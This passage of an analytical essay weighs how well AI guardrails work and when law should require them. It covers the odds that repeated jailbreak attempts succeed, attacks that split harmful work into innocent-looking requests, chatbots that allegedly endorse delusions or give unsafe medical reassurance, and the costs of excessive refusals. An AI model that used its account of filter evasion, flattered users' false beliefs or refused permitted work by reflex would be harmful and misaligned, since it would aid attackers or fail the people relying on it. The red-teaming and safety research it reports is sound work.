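If each attempt to get past a guardrail has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, the attacker has about a 10% chance over 100 attempts and a 63% chance over 1,000. A person might give up before then, but a program can send thousands of requests cheaply. The Star describes a test in which an AI system first refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, then gave detailed instructions after thousands of automated prompts.

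The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they usually are not. Repeating a failed request may achieve very little. Attackers also differ in skill. For example, an average success rate of 1% could mean that one attacker in ten has a method that works 10% of the time, while the other nine have no method that works. After 100 attempts each, nearly all the attackers with the working method would have succeeded. They make up about 10% of all attackers, whereas the formula gives 63%.

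An attacker who sees which requests the filter blocks can change the next one, so the chance of success rises with practice. Anthropic's automated test accounts for this by letting its attacking program make 400 calls to the model, see when the filters block it, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Once an attacker has found a universal jailbreak, later requests are likely to succeed too. If the attacker publishes it, other people can start with a method that works. The developer then has to find the jailbreak and fix the weakness before many people use it.

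Account suspension can greatly reduce the attacker's chances. Suppose that after each failed attempt the developer closes the account with probability d. The chance of success before suspension is:

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 1% and d at 10%, the attacker's chance of success is about 9%, whereas without suspension an attacker who never gave up would eventually succeed. If the attacker can open ten accounts that the developer does not connect, the chance rises to about 62%. Suspension therefore works much better when new accounts are expensive or hard to open. Identity and payment checks can make them so, but they reduce privacy and convenience for everyone else.

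Success also depends on how much help the attacker needs. Someone who wants a single fact might need only one answer, but a cyberattack may take many steps, so a filter that misses half of them still has a good chance of interrupting it. If an attack needs ten steps and each has a 50% chance of success, all ten succeed in about one of every 1,000 runs. The UK institute's results for Fable 5 fit this pattern, since its testers broke through on single questions long before they did on longer tasks. The filter is less effective if the attacker can retry a failed step without starting again.

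### What a better filter cannot detect

Some misuse gets past guardrails because each request is acceptable on its own. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one was permitted work on fixing a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that looked defensive or educational, without telling the model their purpose. When the testers did state the goal, the filters blocked the requests. Four of the ten attempts produced a working exploit, but only because a second, weaker model supplied the critical parts.

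A stricter filter could stop this only by refusing the separate pieces too, and programmers ask for such pieces every day. Reviewing a user's conversations together would not reveal work done on another company's model. Anthropic expects that a less capable model could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help, which would mean Fable 5.1 contributed little. But the weaker model had material from Fable 5.1, and Anthropic does not report testing it on the same tasks without that material.

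A single answer can also serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. This distinction is sensible, but it relies only on who is likely to be asking. A security researcher may have good reason to examine a compiled program, and a dishonest employee may have the source code.

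Models already give beginners substantial help in biology. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without expertise to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with access to advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This measures uplift, the help a model gives beyond other available sources. Such help would be useful to both a new graduate student and someone planning an attack. Writing a feasible plan is easier than carrying it out, but beginners with access to a model also succeeded at some hard practical tasks in the institute's separate laboratory studies.

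A user can also lie about who they are. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Mythos 5 to comply with a harmful request when the user's explanation made it seem legitimate. For example, it was slightly more likely to speak as an extremist when the user called the exercise academic. In long conversations, it sometimes helped before it was clear what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set. The instructions in Anthropic's app partly corrected this, but the model still could not check what users told it.

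Developers verify some users outside the conversation. Organisations with beneficial work in cybersecurity or biology can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). This makes strict filters for everyone else easier to justify, though a dishonest employee of a real laboratory would pass the check.

### Moving to an open-weight model

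If every hosted model refuses to help someone, they can download an open-weight model and remove its guardrails. Davies says open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

The effect of a refusal then depends on how much the user loses by switching to another model. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 report cites outside estimates that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months. A joint British and American assessment, which the institute published in July 2026, found that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cybersecurity. Someone who wants fraudulent emails loses almost nothing, since a fairly old model writes them well. The loss may be large for someone trying to find unknown flaws in a well-protected system, at least until open models catch up.

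The number of people who switch is harder to establish. Red-team tests record whether an attack on one system succeeds, not what a blocked attacker would do next. If an account goes quiet after a refusal, the developer cannot tell from its logs whether the owner downloaded another model, opened a new account, or gave up. A study would have to follow people across services or ask offenders what they did, and offenders have little reason to answer honestly.

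The availability of other models is a good reason not to expect too much from a guardrail, but it does not prove that the guardrail is useless. Many people who misuse a model may never consider the alternatives, and running a powerful open model takes equipment and some technical skill. Skilled and determined people are probably the most likely to switch. They worry security officials most, but they also need the least help from a model.

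### Delay, cost and detection

A guardrail can be useful even if attackers eventually get past it. Strong protection on the most capable models can create what the UK AI Security Institute calls an "adaptation buffer", a period between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when wrongdoers can use it cheaply. In cybersecurity, a few months could be enough for software companies to use the same models to find and fix many flaws in their products. The delay is less useful if nobody uses the time or if defenders have no remedy to prepare.

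Guardrails also make attacks more laborious. The attacks on Fable 5.1 that eventually produced exploits took substantial manual work, and each solved only one task. A professional group might put in that effort, but a teenager with a grudge might not. Expert break-in times can therefore make a guardrail look less effective than it is, because most attackers are probably less capable than the specialists a government hires to break AI systems.

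Repeated failures give the developer a chance to notice misuse, because someone who needs seven hours and hundreds of attempts leaves a much longer record than someone who succeeds with the first message. The developer can use that record only if it still exists. The commentator thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic requires Fable users to let it keep their data for 30 days. This gives investigators time to connect suspicious sessions, but it also means keeping the conversations of many innocent people.

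It is hard to judge how many offenders developers catch. OpenAI lists "offline detection and threat disruption" among Astra's protections, but its safety announcement does not give the number of accounts closed or the harm they had done first. Even a full list of closed accounts would not provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many offenders escaped notice. Bans could rise because detection had improved or because misuse had become more common. It would be more useful to know how long each offender operated before suspension, how many returned, and what the model had already given them.

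Detection is most useful when harm takes time. If a fraudster plans to send thousands of emails over a month, closing the account on the second day prevents most of the damage. A ban comes too late if someone needed only one set of instructions and already has it, though the record may help the police find them before they act. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on blocking the answer to prevent the most serious harms.

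Testing also helps defenders learn from failed guardrails. The UK institute's director, Beaumont (2025), reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that joint tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, which the institute helped to correct. Anthropic also invites outside researchers to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works on a hosted model today may therefore stop working by next week. The attacker then has to find another, but the developer still has to keep looking for unreported weaknesses.

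## How far guardrails protect users who intend no harm

Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no reason to disguise the question, so jailbreaks hardly matter here. Filters search for forbidden content, but in unintentional misuse, the question and the answer often contain none. "Rest at home for a few days" is good advice for a cold, but it could kill someone with a blood clot. The danger depends on the user's situation, which the conversation may reveal only in part. It can also build up over weeks, as in the earlier example of the conversation about suicide. Sometimes the harm comes from what the model left out, such as advice to see a doctor, or from an answer that agrees with a false belief.

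### Health advice

In a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional.

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive in a San Francisco court in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he began using ChatGPT in 2024 for everyday questions and later asked about his symptoms. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, ChatGPT listed possible causes and advised him to see a healthcare provider. The complaint alleges that it suggested this less often as the conversations grew longer. By the summer of 2025, ChatGPT had allegedly diagnosed a nervous-system disorder, told him to stay in his recliner and avoid moving much, and appealed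 to his faith to reassure him. Hours before he collapsed, it allegedly told him that the tenderness in his groin was not dangerous. On 13 July, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. The complaint says his doctors thought immobility was the likely cause.

These allegations are unproven. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. If the complaint is accurate, a content filter would have found little to block, because advice to rest and reassurance about a minor ache are ordinary. A useful guardrail would have had to detect that a man with new symptoms had been sitting still for weeks and that nobody had examined him.

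Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested with 1,298 British adults whether chatbots generally lead people to worse medical decisions. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever method they normally would at home.

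The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenarios directly. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. People with a model were no better at choosing the right course of action than people without one, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out details the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but participants often omitted it from their final answers. Two people described the same kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

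All three models are now old, and the participants only imagined having symptoms. Newer models may ask better questions, but they still depend on what people tell them. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with software simulating the patients, and the results only weakly matched those of real people. This is a reason to be cautious about tests without human users, which make up most of the evidence.

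In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) audited ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They collected 960 responses to 60 case descriptions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether relatives had played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed an emergency department. It made no such mistake in 128 further responses about textbook emergencies such as strokes. Most of the errors concerned a worsening asthma attack, where it identified a warning sign and then explained it away.

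The audit is good evidence that ChatGPT Health can miss an emergency, but not that it misses 52% of them. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that this figure rests on four case descriptions, and that the model had to pick a letter and could not ask questions. They gave the basic versions of those four cases to six other models. In the original format, 17% of the answers were not urgent enough. When the models answered in free text, the figure rose to 50%, but all of those answers recommended same-day care, which the graders had to put in the 24-to-48-hour category.

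Newer models still make this kind of mistake. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 advised less urgent care than needed in 4 of 50 answers to high-risk questions about breathing problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. But tests of newer models cannot establish how an older one behaved. When another family sued over drug advice and an overdose, OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT no longer available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Retiring a hosted model protects future users but may prevent outsiders from testing the model that allegedly caused harm.

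### Delusions and distress in long conversations

A chatbot can strengthen a delusion, a false belief held despite strong evidence against it, simply by being agreeable. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, studied this using transcripts from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm. They selected 589 stretches of conversation, each up to about 20 messages long, in which the chatbot had behaved in ways linked to delusion. At each user message, they gave other models the original conversation up to that point and had them write their own replies, which a further model graded.

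In the original conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, the chatbots endorsed delusions or behaved in similar ways in 86.2% of the graded replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. But the researchers had chosen conversations that went badly, so almost any second attempt would look better. A fairer comparison is with GPT-4o's rate when they ran it again, which was 50.3%. GPT-5.4 also discouraged users from harming themselves or others more often, though still in only 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% originally.

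When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to a conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each extra 100 messages reduced the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for the bad replies in longer histories that the model might imitate. A developer that tests only short conversations will therefore overestimate how well its guardrails protect the people who use the model most.

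The replays have limits. The grading model reached 77.9% accuracy against human labels. The new replies were also not used to continue the conversation, so this method cannot detect whether a better reply at the fifth message would have changed the rest of the exchange.

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) ran matched 16-turn conversations with 30 simulated users to separate the effects of delusion from those of distress. Both versions had the same level of distress, but only one included a delusional belief. The six models recognised distress about equally often in both versions, but some were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user towards help when the distress was part of a delusion. A model might urge a user who spoke plainly of self-harm to contact someone, but treat self-harm as meaningful if the user described it as a spiritual act.

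GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of replies, against 41% to 61% for the four open-weight models. This looks better than GPT-5.4's result in the replays, but GPT-5.5 had written its own side of the conversation from the start, whereas GPT-5.4 took over from a chatbot that had already been agreeing with the user for some time. Developers create the second situation whenever they replace the model behind an existing conversation.

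### Crisis messages, safer models and less flattery

The usual guardrail for a suicidal user is a referral, such as a crisis line's number. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts, and ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis banner for only 4. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, but in none of 16 when he added normal blood test results, although he was in just as much danger. The banner also appeared less reliably when patients had a method in mind, which is usually a sign of greater risk.

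A model can also refer someone to a crisis service in its own words, but these referrals may be incomplete too. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, graders judged the crisis response complete in 12 of 30 cases for ChatGPT, 8 for Gemini and 4 for the Chinese chatbot Doubao. Even a referral that appears every time may not change what someone does. In the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI cites more than 100 crisis prompts, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*. To learn whether referrals work, a developer would need to know how many people contacted the service and what happened to them.

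Developers can also pass a worrying conversation to a model that handles distress better. The large differences between models suggest that this could help a lot. But the developer has to test the replacement, because a bigger or newer model is not always safer. Moore and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 encouraged an emotional or romantic bond in 27.0% of the relevant replies, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason did not clearly change how often it endorsed delusions.

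Developers can also try to make a model flatter users less. People tend to rate agreement highly, so training on their ratings can reward a model for accepting whatever the user believes. Fixing this need not make the model cold. Aquilina and colleagues found that the failures came from accepting the user's premises, not from sympathising with the user's feelings. For example, a model can tell a frightened man that his fear sounds exhausting without agreeing that his neighbours are poisoning him.

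Aquilina and colleagues found that telling models to assess the user's distress before replying did not make them confirm delusions less often. Telling them to check for delusional beliefs and then decide how to respond did help, though the models still intervened less than they did with users who were distressed but not deluded. This method also relies on the model to recognise a delusion, and the models that most needed improvement were bad at this.

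### Children

There is much less evidence about guardrails for children. Bean and colleagues recruited only adults, and researchers could hardly justify exposing a distressed 12-year-old to a chatbot to test its responses. Adult testers can pose as children, but they may not reproduce how a child misunderstands an answer or comes to trust the chatbot. Many children may be affected. The Florida Attorney General alleges in a complaint against OpenAI that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13.

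Stricter rules for users under 18 often depend on age estimation, which infers a user's age from how they use the service. Children mistaken for adults lose the extra protection, and adults mistaken for children may have to hand over private documents to prove their age or go without full access. A developer can reduce one error by accepting more of the other, so a figure for overall accuracy is of little use without both error rates. Even with perfect age estimation, the model would still have to recognise when a diet plan is dangerous for a particular 15-year-old.

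OpenAI says it has also introduced parental controls. These can limit what a child does on an account, but only if a parent knows about the account and is willing to manage it. The child can open another account, and the children at greatest risk may have the least attentive parents. Alerts to parents may also lead a teenager who is afraid of a parent to stop writing about that fear. A developer could learn more about the controls' effects by introducing them to randomly chosen families first and comparing the results than by counting how many parents switched them on.

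### How accurate a warning must be

Crisis messages, routing and alerts all depend on finding the few users who are in danger. In an invented example, a hosted model has 10 million users, and 0.1% of them are in acute danger. A detector correctly flags 90% of them and mistakenly flags 1% of everyone else.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In acute danger | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
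| Not in acute danger | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |
| All users | 108,900 | 9,891,100 | 10,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flags are right. If b is the share of users in danger, s the share of those users whom the detector catches, and f the false-positive rate, the share of correct flags is:

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Because b is small, reducing false positives raises the share of correct flags far more than catching extra cases does. If the detector caught everyone in danger, about 9% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 90% but made a tenth as many false positives, about 47% would be.

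The assumed 0.1% is plausible. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Such signs are not the same as acute danger, but for a group of that size, about 6% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on how the developer responds to a flag. The detector wrongly flags about 11 people for each person in danger it finds, so a response is worthwhile only if it helps a person in danger more than 11 times as much as it harms someone who is not. A helpline message easily meets this standard, because most people can ignore it in a few seconds and it might save a life. Switching to a more careful model also meets it, provided that model still answers the question. Closing the account probably does not, since it would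 cut off 99,900 people who were in no danger and might leave those in danger more alone.

Calling the police based on the flag alone would be indefensible. Officers could turn up at 99,900 homes where nobody was in acute danger, and some of those visits would frighten or hurt people. Human review would reduce false alarms, but reviewers would have to read the private conversations of all 108,900 flagged people. Suppose they confirmed 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms. They would confirm 8,100 people in danger and 4,995 others, so about 62% of the confirmed cases would be real. That might justify contacting someone the user had named for emergencies. Sending the police in every confirmed case would still mean thousands of mistaken visits, so reviewers would need specific evidence of immediate danger each time.

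Errors accumulate if the detector runs every week. If each week's mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about 41% of safe users at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as nurses, crime novelists and people who joke about death. Lange observes that the developer controls the threshold at which its model intervenes. Users cannot see the threshold, so when the model does not intervene, they cannot tell whether it found nothing or the threshold was set high.

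### What excessive caution costs

Chatbots already err towards caution in mental health. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave each of 15 models 112 invented psychiatric cases, each summarised in one message. The models underestimated the urgency of 5.5% of the emergencies, but 763 of their 786 wrong answers across all cases overestimated it. The messages contained everything needed for a decision, which a real person's first message seldom does.

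Physical complaints produce false alarms too. ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 64.8% of responses about patients who could safely have stayed at home. When such patients described only their symptoms, as most users would, the rate was 95.3%. It usually recommended a scheduled appointment and never an emergency department visit, so each mistake had fairly minor consequences. Across millions of users, though, unnecessary appointments take up time that other patients need.

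A false refusal gives the user even less than an over-cautious answer. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes an experiment in which researchers put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions that experts rated as very low risk, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. The review found that chatbots handled intermediate risk badly. The experiment does not show how many of the refusals were false, because a worried parent or a crisis-line volunteer might ask a high-risk question for a good reason. Anthropic's figure of 0.34% for refusals of innocent but sensitive requests does not show this either, because it averages over many subjects.

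A false refusal may do the most harm to the people the guardrail is meant to protect. Someone who has told nobody about their suicidal thoughts may finally type them into a chatbot, get a stock message, have the conversation closed, and conclude that they can't talk about the subject. The studies recorded what chatbots wrote but didn't measure how many people gave up seeking help after reading it. A developer could measure this by asking users later whether they had found help, though those worst off would be the least likely to reply.

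Repeated warnings also become less effective. *CARE-Bench* cites research showing that clinicians override a large share of software alerts about medication. Winters had already seen several doctors who, he says, largely dismissed his symptoms. If ChatGPT had ended every answer by telling him to see a doctor, he might well have learned to ignore that advice. He would have had more reason to act on a warning that his new groin pain, after weeks in a chair, could mean a blood clot and needed urgent attention.

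## When a guardrail should be required

An imperfect guardrail can be worth requiring even if it sometimes gets in the way of honest users. The argument for requiring a particular guardrail has five premises:

1. The misuse is foreseeable.
2. The model gives real uplift towards serious harm.
3. An available guardrail would reduce that harm.
4. The reduction is worth more than the guardrail costs in money, privacy and false refusals.
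5. Neither the market nor the threat of damages would lead the developer to install it.

If all five premises are true, the law should require the guardrail. The argument applies to one guardrail and one kind of misuse at a time, so it could succeed for a filter on questions about growing viruses and fail for a filter on bulk email. Most of the premises concern whether the guardrail is worth having. The last concerns whether a law is needed, since a law would add little if developers would install the guardrail anyway.

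### Foreseeability and uplift

Foreseeability alone rules out few misuses, because someone will predictably use a general-purpose model for most familiar crimes. The other premises limit which of these misuses require a guardrail. Foreseeability is still necessary because lawmakers write a mandate before anyone has been hurt, and they cannot write a rule against a misuse that nobody can describe. Describing the misuse in advance also avoids hindsight bias. Mandates will therefore miss some new kinds of misuse, which courts will have to deal with afterwards.

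Uplift matters because withholding help that anyone can get from a library prevents very little misuse. The UK AI Security Institute found that a model helped beginners plan the recovery of a virus far more than the internet alone did. For that task, the finding is a good answer to developers who might argue that their models only repeat what textbooks contain. Unlike a textbook, a model can correct mistakes and answer follow-up questions. But the finding doesn't show whether models help people write fraudulent emails, so lawmakers would need separate evidence for each kind of misuse.

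The answer also depends on which other sources count as available. Suppose five developers host equally capable models. Each could truthfully say that its model adds nothing beyond the other four, and if the law accepted this argument, none would need a guardrail. Lawmakers can avoid this by comparing each model with sources the rule will not cover, such as books, search engines and open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

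Uplift is a poor fit for unintentional misuse. The woman who asks about a blood thinner is not trying to hurt anyone, so the model cannot help her do it. The equivalent condition is that the model leaves people worse off than the alternative would have, such as searching the web or ringing a doctor. Bean and colleagues made roughly this comparison and found that chatbots left people worse off on one of two measures, so the experiment only partly supports a mandate.

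### Displaced harm

Some attackers will break a guardrail and others will move to an open-weight model, so a guardrail never prevents as much harm as it blocks. It can even make matters worse if a refusal drives a fraudster from a hosted model to a downloaded one, where nobody monitors him.

For a slow crime such as bulk fraud, quietly monitoring the user for a time might therefore do more good than refusing immediately. Monitoring alone would be reckless if a single answer could cause the harm, and in many cases the developer can both refuse the request and report the user. The case for guardrails still holds despite this objection, but estimates of their benefit should exclude any harm that offenders still cause by other means.

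### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand set out the best-known test of whether a precaution is worth its burden in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a barge full of flour broke loose in New York Harbor and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose, so nobody noticed the leak and it sank. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless.

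Hand considered the probability that a barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if:

B < PL

He put no numbers into the formula. He weighed the danger, which rises in a storm or a crowded harbour, against the attendant's freedom, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and left open whether anyone had to be there at night. A developer can limit a guardrail in the same way, for example by watching new accounts more closely than old ones.

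PL is the whole expected loss, and few precautions prevent all of it. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, a teaching note, therefore defines a precaution's benefit as how much it reduces the expected cost of accidents. The note defines the precaution's cost as what the defendant pays, which is too narrow for guardrails because users bear much of the burden of false refusals.

*Harmful Precautions* (Perry, 2024) argues that courts should count the harm a precaution does to other people, which they have mostly ignored. In Perry's example, a bus is taking medical staff to a hospital. Driving more slowly would cost the driver $50 and spare pedestrians $500 of expected harm, so the usual test requires it. But the delay would also deprive patients of about $480 of medical services, bringing the total cost to about $530, more than the harm prevented.

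With both corrections, a guardrail is due when:

C + F < e(1 − s)NL

C is the cost of running the guardrail, including any loss of privacy, and F is the cost of false refusals. N is the number of incidents expected each year without the guardrail, and L is the average loss from each. The guardrail stops a share e of those incidents, and a share s of the stopped offenders then succeed elsewhere.

### A worked example

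Suppose that misuse of a hosted model causes ten incidents a year, each costing $20 million, and that a guardrail would stop half of them. Each year the guardrail costs $15 million to run and wrongly refuses a million requests, at an average cost to users of $20 per request, or $20 million in total. These figures are invented and leave out privacy for simplicity.

| Invented example | 40% succeed elsewhere | 80% succeed elsewhere |
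|---|---|---|
| Incidents stopped | 5 | 5 |
| Stopped incidents that happen elsewhere | 2 | 4 |
| Incidents prevented | 3 | 1 |
| Harm prevented | $60 million | $20 million |
| Running cost and false refusals | $35 million | $35 million |
| Net benefit | $25 million | −$15 million |

The guardrail should be required if 40% of the stopped offenders succeed elsewhere, but not if 80% do. Its benefits equal its costs at 65%. Counting every stopped incident as prevented would put the benefit at $100 million and lead to requiring the guardrail in both cases. Counting only the developer's own $15 million in costs would do the same, because the guardrail prevents $20 million of harm even if 80% of the offenders succeed elsewhere. The right answer depends on how many offenders switch and how much false refusals cost, both of which are hard to measure.

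If a better design cut the cost of false refusals from $20 million to less than $5 million, the guardrail should be required even if 80% of offenders succeeded elsewhere. Anthropic's filters for weapons questions quickly became much cheaper to run, so lawmakers should expect that some guardrails will fail the test one year and pass it the next.

Each guardrail also reduces the value of the next. Suppose the developer has installed this one, and 40% of stopped offenders succeed elsewhere. A second guardrail, also costing $35 million, would stop half of the five incidents that still get through. Allowing for offenders who succeed elsewhere, it would prevent 1.5 incidents, worth $30 million. It should therefore not be required, although it would have been justified as the first guardrail.

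A legislature can reasonably reach a different answer from a court. For example, 80% of the offenders blocked by one developer's guardrail might succeed elsewhere, mainly because rival hosted models lack it. A court judging that developer alone would find the guardrail not worth its cost. But if a law required every developer of a hosted model to install it, the share might fall to 40%, making the guardrail worth its cost for each of them. This is one of the better arguments for a mandate, though it fails if the offenders were switching to open-weight models rather than rival hosted ones.

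### Who bears the costs

Adding up burdens this way means that enough small annoyances can outweigh a death. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* proposes comparing people in pairs, starting with the person who bears the heaviest burden and the one who faces the greatest expected loss. Suppose a guardrail stops a model from tracing private addresses, to protect people from stalkers. The method would compare one journalist's wasted afternoon with one woman's danger, however many journalists were affected. This comparison is harder to apply to a risk spread over millions of people. Nobody knows in advance whom a phishing campaign will hit, so each person's expected loss may be a few pence, which even a wasted afternoon would outweigh.

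Victims also bear the losses that remain under the formula. If 40% of stopped offenders succeed elsewhere, seven incidents a year still happen, five of them with this developer's model. Strangers lose $140 million even though the developer has taken every precaution the formula requires. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* would keep Hand's formula for harm between parties who dealt with each other voluntarily, but would divide the cost of harm to outsiders according to what each side did to cause it. That may be fairer to victims, but lawmakers would still need something like Hand's comparison to decide which guardrails to require.

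### Harms too large or uncertain for the formula

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that someone will engineer an epidemic with a model's help, but lawmakers can still use the formula to work out how much a guardrail must reduce that probability to be required. Suppose the epidemic would cost $1 trillion and the guardrail costs $35 million a year. The guardrail should be required if it reduces the yearly chance of the epidemic by more than about one in 29,000. This narrows the dispute to whether the reduction is that large, and experts who disagree widely about the risk itself might still agree that it is.

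Regulators need less certainty about the danger to require a guardrail that places little burden on developers and users. Anthropic's latest filter for weapons questions costs little to run and seldom interrupts ordinary users, so it looks worthwhile on most estimates of the danger. Restricting a model to approved laboratories is a much greater burden because all other users lose access, so it needs better evidence.

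The probability of harm used to justify a guardrail should rest on some evidence, such as tests that show uplift or misuse attempts recorded in the logs. Otherwise, someone could multiply a trillion-dollar harm by even a small made-up probability and use the result to argue for refusing every question about biology. Caution can also do enormous harm, because a model that refuses vaccine researchers could make a later epidemic worse.

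When the estimates on both sides are little better than guesses, there is good reason to start with a strict filter and loosen it as evidence arrives, because a developer can quickly relax an over-strict filter on a hosted model but nobody can undo an epidemic. This approach depends on someone collecting that evidence.

### Whether the market or damages would be enough

Mandatory guardrails can protect people when developers have too little commercial reason to do so voluntarily. Developers already install many guardrails, and they have some reason to protect users, who can complain or move to a competitor if they get hurt. *The Case for AI Liability*, by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025), argues that third parties have no such influence. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudulent email was never the developer's customer, so she can't take her business elsewhere. Even users can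 react only to dangers they notice. According to his complaint, Winters believed ChatGPT's reassurances until hours before he collapsed.

The threat of damages could give developers the missing reason. In the simplest economic model, a company spends x on care, and the probability p(x) of a harm of size h falls as x rises. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes will choose the level of care that minimises:

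x + p(x)h

This level of care is also the best for society. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that a negligence rule leads to the same level if courts set the standard correctly. No official has to choose a guardrail, because the company has its own reason to look for the right one.

In practice, several of these assumptions fail. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell identifies four considerations that determine whether liability or safety rules will work better:

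- **Knowledge.** Liability has the advantage when companies understand the risks better than the government does. Developers know their models and can read the logs, although a security service may know more about who is trying to build a weapon.
- **Ability to pay.** Rules have the advantage when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause. A large developer could pay for a fraud but not for an epidemic.
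- **Escape from lawsuits.** Rules also have the advantage when victims are unlikely to sue. Someone who loses $200 to a fraudulent email may never learn that a model wrote it, and could not afford a lawyer anyway. If only one victim in ten recovered anything, courts would have to award ten times the loss to give the developer the right incentive.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts act only after harm occurs, whereas inspectors cost money every year, so liability may be cheaper to run. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that they cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

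Shavell concludes that liability suits typical accidents, but that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules as well. Hosted models can cause both kinds of harm. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is often best. Chen and Hua reach a similar result in an economic model of AI, where damages set above the actual harm can work well for ordinary losses but rules can do better at limiting extreme risks. The model covers failures by the AI itself, so it applies to intentional misuse only by analogy.

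Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that can't pay for all the harm it might cause. The developer is worth less than $1 trillion. It can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it would lose everything it owns in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Negligence gives it some reason, because a jury might excuse a company that had taken more care. Even under negligence, though, a developer that has already caused enough harm to bankrupt it may take bigger risks before trial, hoping to earn enough to survive the judgment.

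### Liability's effect on the search for risks

Ramakrishnan objects that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers. This objection is especially serious for AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies that outsiders may be unable to investigate if the companies don't. Strict liability would only partly solve the problem, since proof that a company knew of a danger could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering.

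In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan suggested that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged. He now thinks the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and give independent bodies the power to check that they do.

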